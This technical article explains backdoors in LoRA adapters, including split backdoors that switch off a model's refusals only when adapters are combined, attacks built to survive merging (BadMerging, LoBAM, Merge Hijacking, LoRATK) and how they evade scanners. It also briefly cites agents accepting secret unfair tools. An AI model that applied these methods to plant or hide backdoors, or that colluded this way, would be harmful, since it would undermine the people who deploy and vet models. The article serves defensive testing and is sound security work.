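# Backdoors split across adapters that activate only when the adapters are combined

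## How adapters are combined and how a backdoor can be split

An adapter is a small file that changes how a large pretrained model behaves without changing the model's own weights. People train adapters for narrow purposes, such as a language, a drawing style or a school subject, and publish them on model hubs. Others load these adapters, often several together, into their own copy of the base model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model and that appears only under a condition the attacker chooses. Usually that condition is a phrase or an image pattern in the input, but it can also be the presence of a second adapter. In that case, the attacker publishes two or more adapters that each behave well in a standalone test, with no other adapter loaded on the base model, and the harm appears when a user combines them.

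A split backdoor is divided across adapters and activates only when they are combined. To look for one, a hub or a company has to run combination tests, in which it loads a chosen set of adapters together. Each test's coverage depends on how the software combines the adapters, because programs use the word "merge" for several different calculations.

### What a LoRA adapter is

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, tables of numbers by which it multiplies its intermediate results. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of these numbers and produces a file as large as the original model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. They freeze the original matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they add to it:

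W₀ + BA

W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r, and A is r × k, so the product BA has the same shape as W₀. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. The model multiplies BA by a constant, α/r, before adding it to W₀. This scaled product is the adapter's weight update, the difference between the model's weights with and without the adapter. The formulas below omit the constant. α is stored in the adapter's settings, not in the two matrices, so two adapters with identical matrices but different values of α differ in strength. Someone who compares only the matrices will miss this difference.

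A square matrix with 12,288 rows and columns, the width of the language model GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. At rank 4, the two thin matrices hold 98,304 in total, about 1,500 times fewer. Hu and colleagues also left most of GPT-3's matrices unadapted. Together, these choices shrank the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions of the model therefore take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

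### Why several adapters end up in one model

Files of that size are easy to share. Public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of user-uploaded LoRA adapters, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), and people often deploy them after at most a brief check.

People combine adapters because doing so sometimes combines their skills. Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods*, a post about the company's widely used adapter library, gives an example. One adapter made a model answer in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and another made it give better advice on mental health. The model was asked in Hinglish how to get rid of sad feelings. With the first adapter, it replied in Hinglish but gave little concrete advice. With the second, it gave useful advice in the wrong language. With the merged adapter, it gave concrete suggestions in Hinglish.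 The post also combines a "toy face" adapter with a "pixel art" one for image generation.

Some systems choose the combination automatically. The method in *LoRA on the Go* (2025) selects 20 adapters for each input and merges them, weighting each by its relevance to that input. The combination can therefore differ between users, or between one user's questions, without their knowing it.

### Adding, averaging, TIES and stacking

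Merging means writing several weight updates into one set of weights. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoBAM*, a paper that itself presents an attack on merged models, set out the general scheme: subtract the base model from each fine-tuned model to get its update, aggregate the updates, and add the result back to the base. For two LoRA adapters the simplest version is

W₀ + λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂

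where λ₁ and λ₂ are the merge coefficients. Task arithmetic, one common method, adds the updates and multiplies the sum by a single coefficient. Simple averaging of N adapters sets every coefficient to 1/N. PEFT lets the user choose a coefficient for each adapter, including negative ones, which are meant to subtract an adapter's effect.

Averaging adapters weakens each one more as their number grows. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained 150 adapters, each on one Wikipedia article, and asked the model for facts from the articles without showing it the text. Merges of 16 or more adapters recovered 12 to 16 per cent of the advantage that an article's own adapter had over the base model, and the researchers could not distinguish this from zero. A harmful behaviour may fade in the same way, so finding none in an averaged merge does not show that the same adapters are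 safe at full strength.

TIES merging treats each number in the updates separately. According to Hugging Face's *Model merging*, it first trims redundant values, then chooses one sign for each position, and then averages only the values with that sign. Suppose two adapters would change a certain weight by +0.5 and −0.3. The positive value is larger in magnitude, so TIES keeps +0.5. If a third adapter would also change that weight by −0.3, the negative values together outweigh the positive one, and the merged change becomes −0.3. Testing a pair of adapters under TIES therefore does not show how the pair will behave in a larger set. DARE, a related method, deletes a random share of the values and enlarges the rest to compensate, so two DARE merges of the same adapters with the same coefficients can differ.

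Stacking leaves the base weights alone. The software keeps the adapters separate in memory and, for an input x to a layer, computes

W₀x + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

Mathematically, this is the same as merging the two updates with both coefficients at 1, because multiplying x by a sum of matrices gives the same result as multiplying x by each matrix and adding the results. In practice, rounding can make the outputs differ. Pulici and colleagues trained adapters on a base model compressed to 4 bits per weight and at first evaluated them after merging them into a 16-bit copy. When they evaluated the unmerged adapters on the 4-bit base instead, the gain they were measuring fell by 0.045, to 0.094.

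### Adding products and adding factors

The formulas above add products: the software multiplies B by A for each adapter and then adds the results. Some merge options take a shortcut. They add the B matrices to each other and the A matrices to each other, and let the model multiply the two sums. The merged file stays as small as a single adapter, but the model receives a different update:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

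The last two products are cross terms. Neither adapter contains them. The smallest possible case makes this visible. Let A₁ read only the first coordinate of the input and B₁ write only to the first coordinate of the output, and let A₂ and B₂ do the same for the second coordinate. The sum of the products is

[1 0; 0 1]

(a semicolon separates the rows), so each input coordinate affects only its own output coordinate. The product of the sums is

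[1 1; 1 1]

and now the first input coordinate also affects the second output coordinate, and the other way round. Standalone tests of the two adapters never exercise those routes, and neither does a test with the two adapters stacked.

With N adapters there are N(N−1) cross terms, so five adapters produce 20 and ten produce 90. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) shows in its appendix that when the factors are weighted by λ and 1−λ, the adapters' own updates are weighted by λ² and (1−λ)². With equal weights, each adapter therefore acts at a quarter of its strength. Negating both factors of an adapter adds it instead of subtracting it, because (−B)(−A) = BA. AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, the guide to a second adapter library, accordingly lists a variant that negates only B.

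Names are a poor guide to which sum a program does. Yin and colleagues use "simple averaging" for an average of the weight updates. For Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Merging LoRAs like Playing LEGO*, "weight averaging" is an average of the A matrices and an average of the B matrices, and they call the average of the adapters' outputs an "ensemble". In PEFT the post from Hugging Face settles most of the question:

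| Option in PEFT | What it combines | Cross terms |
|---|---|---|
| Several adapters active at once | Each adapter's output, at run time | No |
| `cat` | The products, by placing the factors side by side in one larger adapter | No |
| `svd` | The products, then compressed to a lower rank | No |
| `linear` | The A matrices and the B matrices separately | Yes |
| `ties`, `dare_linear`, `dare_ties`, `magnitude_prune` | The A matrices and the B matrices separately, after trimming or random deletion | Yes |
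| The same four with `_svd` at the end | The products, after trimming or random deletion, then compressed | No |

The `cat` option comes closest to stacking, but it produces a larger adapter, whose rank is the sum of the input adapters' ranks. The `svd` option adds no cross terms but can discard part of the sum. Two rank-8 updates can add up to a rank-16 update, but by default `svd` keeps only the rank of the largest input adapter, here 8.

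A user's choice among these depends partly on hardware and habit. Hugging Face's *LoRA* reference page lists `svd` as the default in version 0.20.0 of the library. But `svd` does not work with 16-bit weights, and the page's example loads a model in 16 bits and merges two adapters with `linear`, at weights 0.7 and 0.3. The post recommends `cat` first and `linear` next, so both sums are in ordinary use.

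PEFT's factor merge also avoids the squared weights. Pulici and colleagues found that version 0.18.1 scales each factor by the square root of its adapter's weight, so the adapter's own update gets the weight the user intended. The cross terms remain. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, each cross term would get a weight of about 0.46, more than the 0.3 given to the second adapter's own update.

Researchers disagree about how much the cross terms affect ordinary performance. Tang, Yadav and colleagues argue in *LoRA Merging with SVD* that they interfere with the adapters' skills and that merging the products works better. In *LoRI* (2025), which trains adapters so that they barely overlap, the interference is minor, though concatenation still does better than adding factors. Pulici and colleagues object that the factor merge in Tang's comparison also shrank each adapter's own update to 1/N² of its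 strength, so part of the loss may come from scale. They had made the same mistake in their own merges, which kept 0.82 of the original score with four adapters but only 0.62 with 32. They attributed this decline to merging itself until a correctly scaled merge removed it. At matched scale, adding factors and adding products gave results that differed by at most 0.035 on their documents, and the clear differences favoured the version with cross terms. However, they estimate that the loss Zheng, Wang and colleagues found on eight vision tasks in *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) was about ten points, also at matched scale. Because the effect varies with the adapters, the safe course is to test with the merge method, coefficients and precision that the deployment will use.

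### Backdoors, triggers and attack success rate

According to *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a backdoor attack aims to make the model do what the attacker specified when a trigger is present, but perform normally on clean inputs. An input trigger is a pattern in the prompt or image that switches the backdoor on. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

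Lelle studied a backdoor in a single adapter. The adapter turns a small language model into a filter that labels incoming prompts as harmless or as "injections", which are attempts to smuggle instructions into an application. The trigger is the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, at the start of the prompt. Lelle added it to the 60 injections in the test set and counted how many the filter let through. The attack success rate was 1.7 per cent (one prompt) with a clean adapter and 100 per cent with a backdoored one. Both adapters had the same accuracy on the unaltered test set, 95.7 per cent, so a buyer who tested only accuracy would not have detected the backdoor. Lelle counted an answer with neither label as a success for the attacker, and a scoring rule that did not could give a lower rate on the same outputs.

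That backdoor sits in one file, and a standalone test with the right phrase exposes it. With a split backdoor, no phrase exposes either file when it is tested alone. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request only when some internal signal passes 1.0, and the base model's signal stays at 0. Two adapters, one published as a style adapter and the other as a mathematics adapter, each raise the signal by 0.6. The model refuses with either one loaded alone, but with both loaded the signal reaches 1.2 and the model answers. The numbers are invented and a real network has many such signals, but the same principle applies. Stacking adapters adds their weight updates together, but the resulting behaviour need not be the sum of their separate effects, because the layers of a neural network contain non-linear steps. In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) built working pairs of this kind that switch off a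 model's refusals when combined.

The same example shows why a description of a combination should include the coefficients. If a tester averages the two adapters, each contributes 0.3, the signal reaches only 0.6 and the model refuses. The pair passes the test, but the backdoor still activates when a user stacks the adapters. A split backdoor may also need a trigger in the input, in which case the tester has to combine the right adapters and supply the trigger in the same test.

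### What "composite backdoor" means

The literature often calls such attacks composite backdoors, but it also uses the phrase for other problems. Lin and colleagues used it in 2020 for a trigger that combines benign features in one input and so needs no foreign-looking pattern. Huang and colleagues used it in 2024 for trigger words scattered over several parts of one prompt. In both cases the input is composite, and one model can hold the entire backdoor. Huo and colleagues put the attack of Huang and colleagues into single LoRA adapters on three base models and measured attack success rates between 75 and 83 per cent before any defence. A tester can find this backdoor without combining adapters, but still has to try the right trigger words.

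Later papers use "composite backdoor" for harm spread over several models or adapters. Ding applies the term to attacks that divide the payload among adapters and also require particular words in the prompt. He distinguishes these from his own attack, which requires only the combination. Both are split backdoors in the sense used here, since the files cause harm only when combined.

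## Tell backdoors that survive merging from backdoors that merging creates

Someone vetting adapters has to decide first which of two attacks to look for. A surviving backdoor is in a single adapter, and the attacker designs it to keep working after a user merges that adapter with others. Testing the adapter alone can expose this backdoor if the tester supplies the right input trigger, but detecting a split backdoor requires testing the adapters together.

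The two are easy to confuse because papers on both describe attacks on "model merging". BadMerging and LoBAM are backdoors that survive merging. Each uses a single malicious upload, and every other model in the merge is benign. Colluding LoRA, TrojanMerge, MergeBackdoor and LoRango are split backdoors, which activate only when their parts are combined. The first two switch off refusals, MergeBackdoor responds to an input trigger, and LoRango relies on one adapter detecting the other.

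### Why averaging weakens an ordinary backdoor

Most backdoor attacks are designed for victims who run the attacker's model unchanged. Merging changes the model by multiplying the malicious weight update by a merge coefficient, which is often small. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on image classifiers by merging six fine-tuned copies of CLIP, a model that matches images with written class names. One copy carried a backdoor made with BadNets, an older attack that trains a model to assign any image with a certain small patch to the attacker's class. The merge multiplied every update by 0.3, and the attack's success rate fell from 100 to 4.99 per cent. Among the four older attacks tested, the success rate of the most resilient attack fell from 100 to 20.88 per cent on the same task.

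To find out why, they varied the coefficient and tracked the features of images with the trigger. Features are the numbers that the image encoder produces for the model to compare with the class names. At a coefficient of 0, the features were scattered according to what each image showed. As the coefficient increased to 1, they moved into a tight cluster inside the target class. At a small coefficient, they were still too far from the cluster.

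Suppose a backdoor activates when some internal signal passes 1.0, and the trigger makes a malicious update raise that signal by 1.5. The updated model misbehaves on its own when the trigger is present. If that model is averaged with five others, the update shrinks to a sixth of its size, so the signal reaches only 0.25 and the backdoor doesn't activate.

The same weakening occurs in language models. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) put a BadNets backdoor into one of three fine-tuned language models and merged the three. They repeated this with Llama-3-8B, Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B as the base model. Each time, the attack success rate on the attacker's own task fell from 100 per cent to 0 after merging.

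A hub cannot dismiss ordinary backdoors on these grounds, because many users load one adapter alone or stack several at full strength. Two attacks work without any merging. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a coding adapter that inserted the word "Amazon" into 85 per cent of answers to questions about OpenAI. It scored 0.194 on a coding benchmark, against 0.198 for a clean adapter. The image-generation adapter in *When LoRA Betrays* produces a picture of the attacker's choice when the prompt contains a certain text, with an attack success rate of 99.8 per cent.

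### BadMerging: one upload for a range of coefficients

An attacker who wants a backdoor to survive merging does not know which coefficient the user will choose, so Zhang and colleagues made the backdoor work at both ends of the range. They computed a patch that fools the unmodified base model (a coefficient of 0), then trained the malicious model (a coefficient of 1) to respond to the same patch. In the invented example, the patch alone would raise the signal to 1.1 and the malicious update would add up to 0.4, so the signal would stay between 1.1 and 1.5 at every coefficient from 0 to 1. In a real model the boundary of the target class is curved, and some images left the class halfway between the two ends. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained the malicious model on blends of the features from both ends.

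When the attacker's task was CIFAR100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the merged model's attack success rate was 98.14 per cent under task arithmetic and between 96.71 and 99.48 per cent under four other merge methods. Each half of the design was much less effective alone. Under task arithmetic, the computed patch reached 18.2 per cent without a backdoor in the upload, and the training on blends reached 21.76 per cent without the computed patch. The merged model's accuracy on clean images averaged 76.39 per cent over its tasks, compared with 76.51 per cent for a merge without the attack.

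Zhang and colleagues also tested the upload before merging and found an attack success rate of 100 per cent, so a tester who had the patch would find this backdoor without merging anything. Detection is much harder without the patch. Neural Cleanse is a tool that searches for a class that an unusually small pattern can force the model to predict. When the researchers ran it on both the upload and the merged model, the anomaly score averaged about 1.2, well below the threshold of 2 for flagging a backdoor.

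The figures above come from on-task attacks, in which the target class belongs to the malicious model's advertised task. In an off-task attack, the target class belongs to someone else's task. For example, the attacker might publish a CIFAR100 model but target "stop sign" in a set of traffic signs. When the target was a make of car from a set of car photographs, the merged model's attack success rate ranged from 89.21 to 96.28 per cent, depending on the merge method. Zhang and colleagues gave no standalone rate for these attacks, because nobody would use the upload by itself for the other task. A hub that tests an upload only on its advertised task could miss such a backdoor. With CLIP models, the tester can look for it by supplying class names from other tasks.

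In one of their control experiments, an upload that came with the computed patch but had no backdoor of its own responded to the patch 0.45 per cent of the time alone and 52.27 per cent of the time after TIES merging. The cause was a weakness in the base model, which clean fine-tuning had largely repaired and merging partly brought back, but the result looks like a split backdoor. Under task arithmetic, the patch also fooled a merge of only the benign models, with no CIFAR100 model in it, 96.44 per cent of the time. Before attributing a result to a split backdoor, a tester should run the same trigger on the base model and on the merge without the suspected upload.

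### LoBAM: amplifying the backdoor part

BadMerging assumed an attacker who could fine-tune every weight. Yin and colleagues tested whether the attack still works when the attacker has only enough resources for LoRA. They used ViT-L/14, a larger image encoder from the CLIP family, and merged the models of five benign users and one attacker. They tried three sets of six tasks and four merge methods: simple averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and AdaMerging, which learns a separate coefficient for each model. By default, the benign users fine-tuned all their weights, and the attacker used rank-8 LoRA.

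BadMerging was much less effective with LoRA. Its on-task attack success rate fell from 98.56 per cent with full fine-tuning to 57.33 per cent with rank-8 LoRA, and its off-task rate fell from 98.27 to 35.30 per cent. Doubling the rank to 16 raised the on-task rate only to 58.62 per cent. Yin and colleagues suspected that the LoRA updates were too small. The straight-line distance between the malicious model's weights and the base model's was 129.37 with full fine-tuning and 5.30 with rank-8 LoRA.

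Their remedy, LoBAM, starts from two models that the attacker fine-tunes on the same task, one with the backdoor and one without. The attacker publishes

upload = benign + λ(malicious − benign)

The difference in brackets approximates the part of the weights that carries the backdoor, and λ amplifies it. Write b for the benign model's weight update and m for malicious − benign. The upload's own update is then b + λm. If u₁ to u₅ are the updates of the five other users, simple averaging of the six gives

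(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ + u₅)/6 + b/6 + (λ/6)m

With λ = 1, the attacker publishes the malicious model unchanged, and the backdoor part keeps a sixth of its strength after merging. With λ = 6, the factor λ/6 equals 1, so the backdoor part has its full strength after merging, while the attacker's benign part still counts for only a sixth. The λ = 6 upload contains the backdoor part at six times its original strength when loaded alone or stacked with others at a coefficient of 1.

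LoBAM reached an on-task attack success rate of 99.40 per cent under task arithmetic on the tasks where BadMerging had reached 57.33. On the same tasks, it reached 98.69 per cent under simple averaging, 98.12 under TIES and 74.51 under AdaMerging. Under task arithmetic, the rate levelled off at a λ of about 3.5, which is less amplification than the averaging example suggests is needed. This fits the coefficient of 0.3 that Zhang and colleagues used for task arithmetic, since 3.5 × 0.3 is 1.05.

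AdaMerging gave some protection only when the benign users fine-tuned all their weights. When everyone used LoRA, as on an adapter hub, LoBAM's success rate was at least 98.31 per cent under all four merging methods. Merging eight models instead of six made little difference, with the on-task success rate under task arithmetic still between 93.85 and 96.41 per cent.

Yin and colleagues also tested a cruder method, in which the attacker multiplies the malicious model by λ before publishing it. The attack success rate dropped below 1 per cent once λ exceeded 2, which they attribute to enlarging all the weights indiscriminately. Their formula, as printed, multiplies the base model's weights along with the update, which would damage almost any network. An attacker could instead multiply only an adapter's update by raising α in the adapter's settings, and this result does not show that doing so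 is harmless.

### What LoBAM's stealth tests can show

Yin and colleagues argue that LoBAM is hard to detect, based on four checks. Two inspect the uploaded weights, and two test the merged model for a backdoor.

For the first check, the researchers took 60 benign and 20 malicious models and used t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data, to reduce the weights of each layer to a point in three dimensions. The two groups overlapped in the plots, which is evidence that someone looking at such plots would not pick out the malicious uploads. It is weak evidence about other detectors, because t-SNE discards most of the information in a layer, possibly including differences that another method would use. It is no evidence about behaviour, because a model plotted among benign ones can still respond to its trigger every time.

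The comparison of distances from the base model gives numbers:

| Model | Distance from the base model |
|---|---|
| Benign users' models | 61.82 |
| LoBAM, λ = 6 | 57.03 |
| LoBAM, λ = 8 | 79.54 |
| LoBAM, λ = 10 | 102.08 |
| LoBAM, λ = 15 | 158.45 |

At λ = 6, a limit on distance from the base model would not separate the upload from the benign models. But in the default set-up the benign users had fine-tuned all their models' weights, which moves a model much further than LoRA usually does. The attacker's rank-8 model was only 5.30 from the base before amplification. If the benign adapters on a hub are at similar distances, an upload at 57 would be about ten times as far from the base as they are. A hub that accepts only LoRA adapters should compare each upload with other adapters of the same rank and base model. This check may work better there than the published comparison suggests.

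Yin and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and Scale-Up on the merged models. Scale-Up multiplies an image's pixel values and counts an unchanged prediction as a sign of a trigger. Neural Cleanse gave scores between 0.83 and 1.57, below its threshold of 2, and Scale-Up gave scores between 0.32 and 0.64, below its threshold of 0.9. Neither tool flagged the backdoor at these settings, so a user who scanned only the finished merge with them would miss it. The researchers did not run either tool on the uploaded file, where the backdoor part is several times stronger, so the results do not show whether a hub could catch it on arrival.

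### Whether the LoBAM upload works alone

Yin and colleagues report LoBAM's attack success rate only after merging, so their paper does not show whether the upload is active on its own, although the arithmetic suggests it should be.

Yuan and colleagues made the missing measurement on language models, using LoBAM as a baseline for their own attack. They tried λ = 2 and λ = 3.5 on Llama-3-8B, Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B, with a rare word as the trigger. Before merging, the uploaded model's attack success rate was 100 per cent in all six cases. After they merged it with two clean models by task arithmetic, the rate on Llama-3-8B was 0.4 per cent at λ = 2 and 100 per cent at λ = 3.5. If each model counts for a third, the backdoor part has about 0.67 of its original strength at λ = 2 and 1.17 at λ = 3.5, so the results agree with the formula. However, the strength at which a backdoor starts to work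 differs between models. At λ = 2, the attack already succeeded 75.6 per cent of the time on the merged Qwen-7B and 87.6 per cent on the merged Mistral-7B.

The amplification also made the upload worse at its advertised task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Guessing would be right about half the time, but on Llama-3-8B the upload scored 6 per cent at λ = 2 and 0 at λ = 3.5, presumably because it no longer gave answers in the expected form. A hub would reject such a file after a routine accuracy test. On Qwen-7B at λ = 2, the upload still scored 69.2 per cent, compared with at least 86 for a clean one.

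A rival team got these results by adapting an image attack to language models, and the original uploads may behave better on clean images. Still, the results give a defender no reason to treat LoBAM as dormant before merging. Yuan and colleagues also tried BadMerging, which scored 0 both before and after merging, but they left out the computed trigger that Zhang and colleagues found essential. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how BadMerging would perform on language models with a trigger made for them.

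### A surviving backdoor in merged language models

Merge Hijacking avoids the loss of accuracy. As in LoBAM, the attacker isolates and amplifies the difference between a backdoored model and a clean one, but then trains the result to restore accuracy on the upload's advertised task. On Llama-3-8B, the upload scored 80.8 per cent on the sentence task before merging, the same as a clean upload, so an accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor. With the trigger word in the prompt, the upload gave the attacker's fixed output every time.

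After three models were merged by task arithmetic, the attack success rate was still 100 per cent, including on two tasks the attacker had not trained for. With three other merge methods, it stayed at or above 89.2 per cent on all three base models. When Yuan and colleagues merged an upload with two published mathematics models, one of them from Nvidia, the rate was 81.2 per cent on the sentence task and 76.8 per cent on school mathematics problems.

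The attack depends on the user's merge settings. In experiments, the backdoor remained highly effective when the malicious adapter's share of the merge was 0.2 but became weak at lower shares. Testing a merge that gives the adapter a small share can therefore miss a backdoor that a tester who knows the trigger would catch by testing the adapter alone.

Defences that act after merging gave mixed results. Rewording each prompt with another language model sometimes removed the trigger word and lowered the attack success rate to between 38.4 and 45.0 per cent. CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words in the output with those of a reference model, lowered the rate to 0 when the attack made the model output a fixed word, but the rate stayed at 70 per cent or more when the attack made the model give the wrong label. In the fixed-word test, CleanGen also cut the score on a clean hate-speech task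 from 84.8 to 56.8 per cent. Further fine-tuning and pruning of the merged model left the attack success rate at 100 per cent.

Yuan and colleagues also merged two malicious uploads, each with its own trigger word and output. This experiment still concerns backdoors that survive merging, because each upload contains a complete one. The six attack success rates they report are identical to the clean-task scores in their test of fine-tuning and pruning, so they are probably a copying error and should not count as evidence of how two such backdoors interact.

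### LoRATK: one backdoor in many uploads

*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who trains one backdoor adapter, merges it into useful adapters that other people have published, and uploads the merged adapters under new names. Each uploaded file contains the whole backdoor, so testing the files individually is again the right approach.

Merging weakens the attacker's backdoor, just as it weakens what other people's adapters have learned. When adapters for commonsense questions were merged simply on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate averaged 55.33 per cent. Placing the backdoor only in the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately between the attention layers, raised this to 95.83 per cent. The merged adapters scored 84.82 per cent on the commonsense tasks, compared with 87.53 per cent for the clean ones. The loss was larger for programming,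 where the score fell from 43.7 to 34.87 per cent.

Knowing which part of an adapter holds the backdoor helps an investigator who already has a suspicious file and its trigger. In one backdoored adapter, removing the feed-forward part lowered the attack success rate from 100 per cent to 0, while removing any other part left it at 100. A hub cannot rely on an unusual layout to find such files, because Liu and colleagues also built a version with the same layout as many ordinary adapters.

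The large number of uploads creates a further problem for people who merge. Suppose two of them have the updates t₁ + m and t₂ + m, where t₁ and t₂ are the useful parts and m is the shared backdoor. Their average is

(t₁ + t₂)/2 + m

The useful parts are at half strength, but the backdoor is at full strength, even though the attacker did not amplify it. This result is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that the user adds products, since adding factors would also create cross terms. The adapters do not form a split backdoor, because testing either one alone with the trigger exposes it. If the attacker weakened m until neither adapter responded to the trigger alone but the two together did, the same arithmetic would describe a split backdoor.

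The table sorts the attacks by what a tester would need in order to see them.

| Attack | Malicious uploads needed | Active in a standalone test | Input trigger needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | One | Yes, 100%; mostly lost after averaging | Yes |
| *When LoRA Betrays* | One | Yes, 99.8% | Yes |
| BadMerging | One | Yes, 100% on-task; not measured off-task | Yes |
| LoBAM | One | Not reported for images; 100% in the language-model tests | Yes |
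| Merge Hijacking | One | Yes, 100% | Yes |
| LoRATK | One, though the attacker can publish many | Yes, 95.83% on average with commonsense adapters | Yes |
| Colluding LoRA, TrojanMerge | Two or more | No | No |
| MergeBackdoor | Two or more | No | Yes |

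## Adapters that together switch off refusals

Colluding LoRA and TrojanMerge need no input trigger, so testing with a plain list of harmful requests reveals either attack once the right files are combined in the model. However, the two attacks may work at different coefficients. Ding tested Colluding LoRA with the adapters added at full strength, whereas TrojanMerge is designed for averaging.

### How two safe updates add up to a harmful one

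Each layer of a language model produces intermediate results, which are long lists of numbers that can be pictured as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identifies a direction in this space that controls refusal in chat models. Removing this direction from a model's intermediate results largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. An adapter could therefore weaken refusals by pushing the intermediate results in the direction opposite to this one.

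Let r be the direction that leads away from refusal, scaled to length 1. For an input x, adapter i changes a layer's output by BᵢAᵢx, and the part of this change that lies along r is the adapter's push:

pᵢ = r · BᵢAᵢx

With merge coefficients λ₁ and λ₂, the total push is λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂. In the invented example of the style and mathematics adapters, each adapter has a push of 0.6 and refusal fails when the total exceeds 1.0, so refusal fails when λ₁ + λ₂ is greater than about 1.67.

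| How the user loads the adapters | λ₁, λ₂ | Total push | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter alone | 1, 0 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Both averaged | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Both merged with unequal weights | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Both slightly weakened | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.96 | Yes |
| Both weakened less | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.08 | No |
| Both stacked at full strength | 1, 1 | 1.2 | No |

An attacker can also use more than two adapters. If three adapters push 0.4 each, any two add up to 0.8 and the model still refuses. Refusals switch off only when all three are combined and reach 1.2, so a tester who tried every pair would miss the backdoor.

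In this example, averaging safe adapters can never produce a harmful combination. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so if every adapter pushes less than 1.0, their average does too. This need not hold for real models, and it does not hold for TrojanMerge.

Some indirect evidence suggests that refusal has a threshold. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), researchers offered AI agents secret tools that would give them an unfair advantage. Anthropic's model Claude never accepted when the researchers removed one warning cue at a time from the offer, but always accepted when they removed all the cues at once. The researchers consider this consistent with a threshold, though they did not test the mechanism inside the model.

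Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each, with the directions for safety refusals closer to one another than to those for refusals of tasks the model cannot do. Combining adapters may therefore weaken some refusals more than others, and a test that uses only one kind of harmful request could miss the weakened refusals.

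### Colluding LoRA's aims and results

In Colluding LoRA, each adapter must do its advertised job, and the model must still refuse harmful requests when only one adapter is loaded. When the full set is loaded, the model should comply with harmful requests in general, without any special wording. Ding built such sets for the chat models Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-2B, tested them on AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, and scored the answers with two automatic judges. *LoRango* (2026) applies the same principle to image generators, where one adapter responds to the presence of another specific adapter.

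On Llama3-8B, HarmBench's classifier labelled 5.6 per cent of the base model's answers as successful attacks. The rate was 0.9 or 1.6 per cent with one colluding adapter loaded, depending on the adapter, and 60.5 per cent with both. A hub that ran HarmBench on each upload separately would have concluded that each adapter made the model slightly safer.

The adapters were also useful, since one imitated Shakespeare's style and the other improved the model's mathematics. Ding measured both skills by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The style adapter lowered perplexity on Shakespearean text from 15.91 to 5.64, and the mathematics adapter lowered it on school mathematics problems from 3.49 to 2.03. The combined adapters kept most of both gains, with perplexities of 5.86 and 2.26. A user who combined them for their advertised skills would therefore get both and have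 little reason to remove either adapter.

Combining the adapters did not noticeably reduce general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Llama3-8B scored 67.76 per cent without adapters and 67.40 per cent with the pair. Gemma2-2B's score fell from 57.57 to 56.78 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 73.42 to 74.23 per cent. A company that checked a combination only for lost ability would probably approve all three. The weight scanners Ding tried on the single adapters did not flag them either.

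The HarmBench result is better evidence than the AdvBench result that the pair switches off refusals broadly. Ding used AdvBench in both training and testing, so the adapters' success on it may partly reflect requests they were trained on.

HarmBench's classifier is also a reasonable judge. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) labelled 100 model responses by hand and measured how well two automatic judges agreed with their labels, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. HarmBench's classifier scored 0.78. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety filter, scored 0.42 and gave success rates 10 to 40 points higher. Errors by HarmBench's classifier could explain a difference of a few points between two combinations, but hardly a rise from below 2 per cent to 60.5 per cent.

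### Whether the harm is specific to the pair

A sceptic could object that merging any two adapters might weaken refusals. To test this, Ding trained a benign adapter for coding and combined it with each colluding adapter in turn. These are his HarmBench results on Llama3-8B, including the runs with larger sets:

| Loaded on Llama3-8B | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.6% |
| Either colluding adapter alone | 0.9% and 1.6% |
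| Both colluding adapters | 60.5% |
| Benign coding adapter alone | 16.0% |
| Coding and style adapters | 16.4% |
| Coding and mathematics adapters | 4.3% |
| One openly harmful adapter | 52.5% |
| Three colluding adapters | 65.4% |
| Four colluding adapters | 65.1% |

Neither mixed pair came close to 60.5 per cent, so combining two adapters is not enough by itself to activate the attack. But the coding adapter alone nearly tripled the base model's rate, although nobody had designed it to cause harm. A hub that rejected every adapter with a higher rate than the base model would reject this one and accept both colluding adapters.

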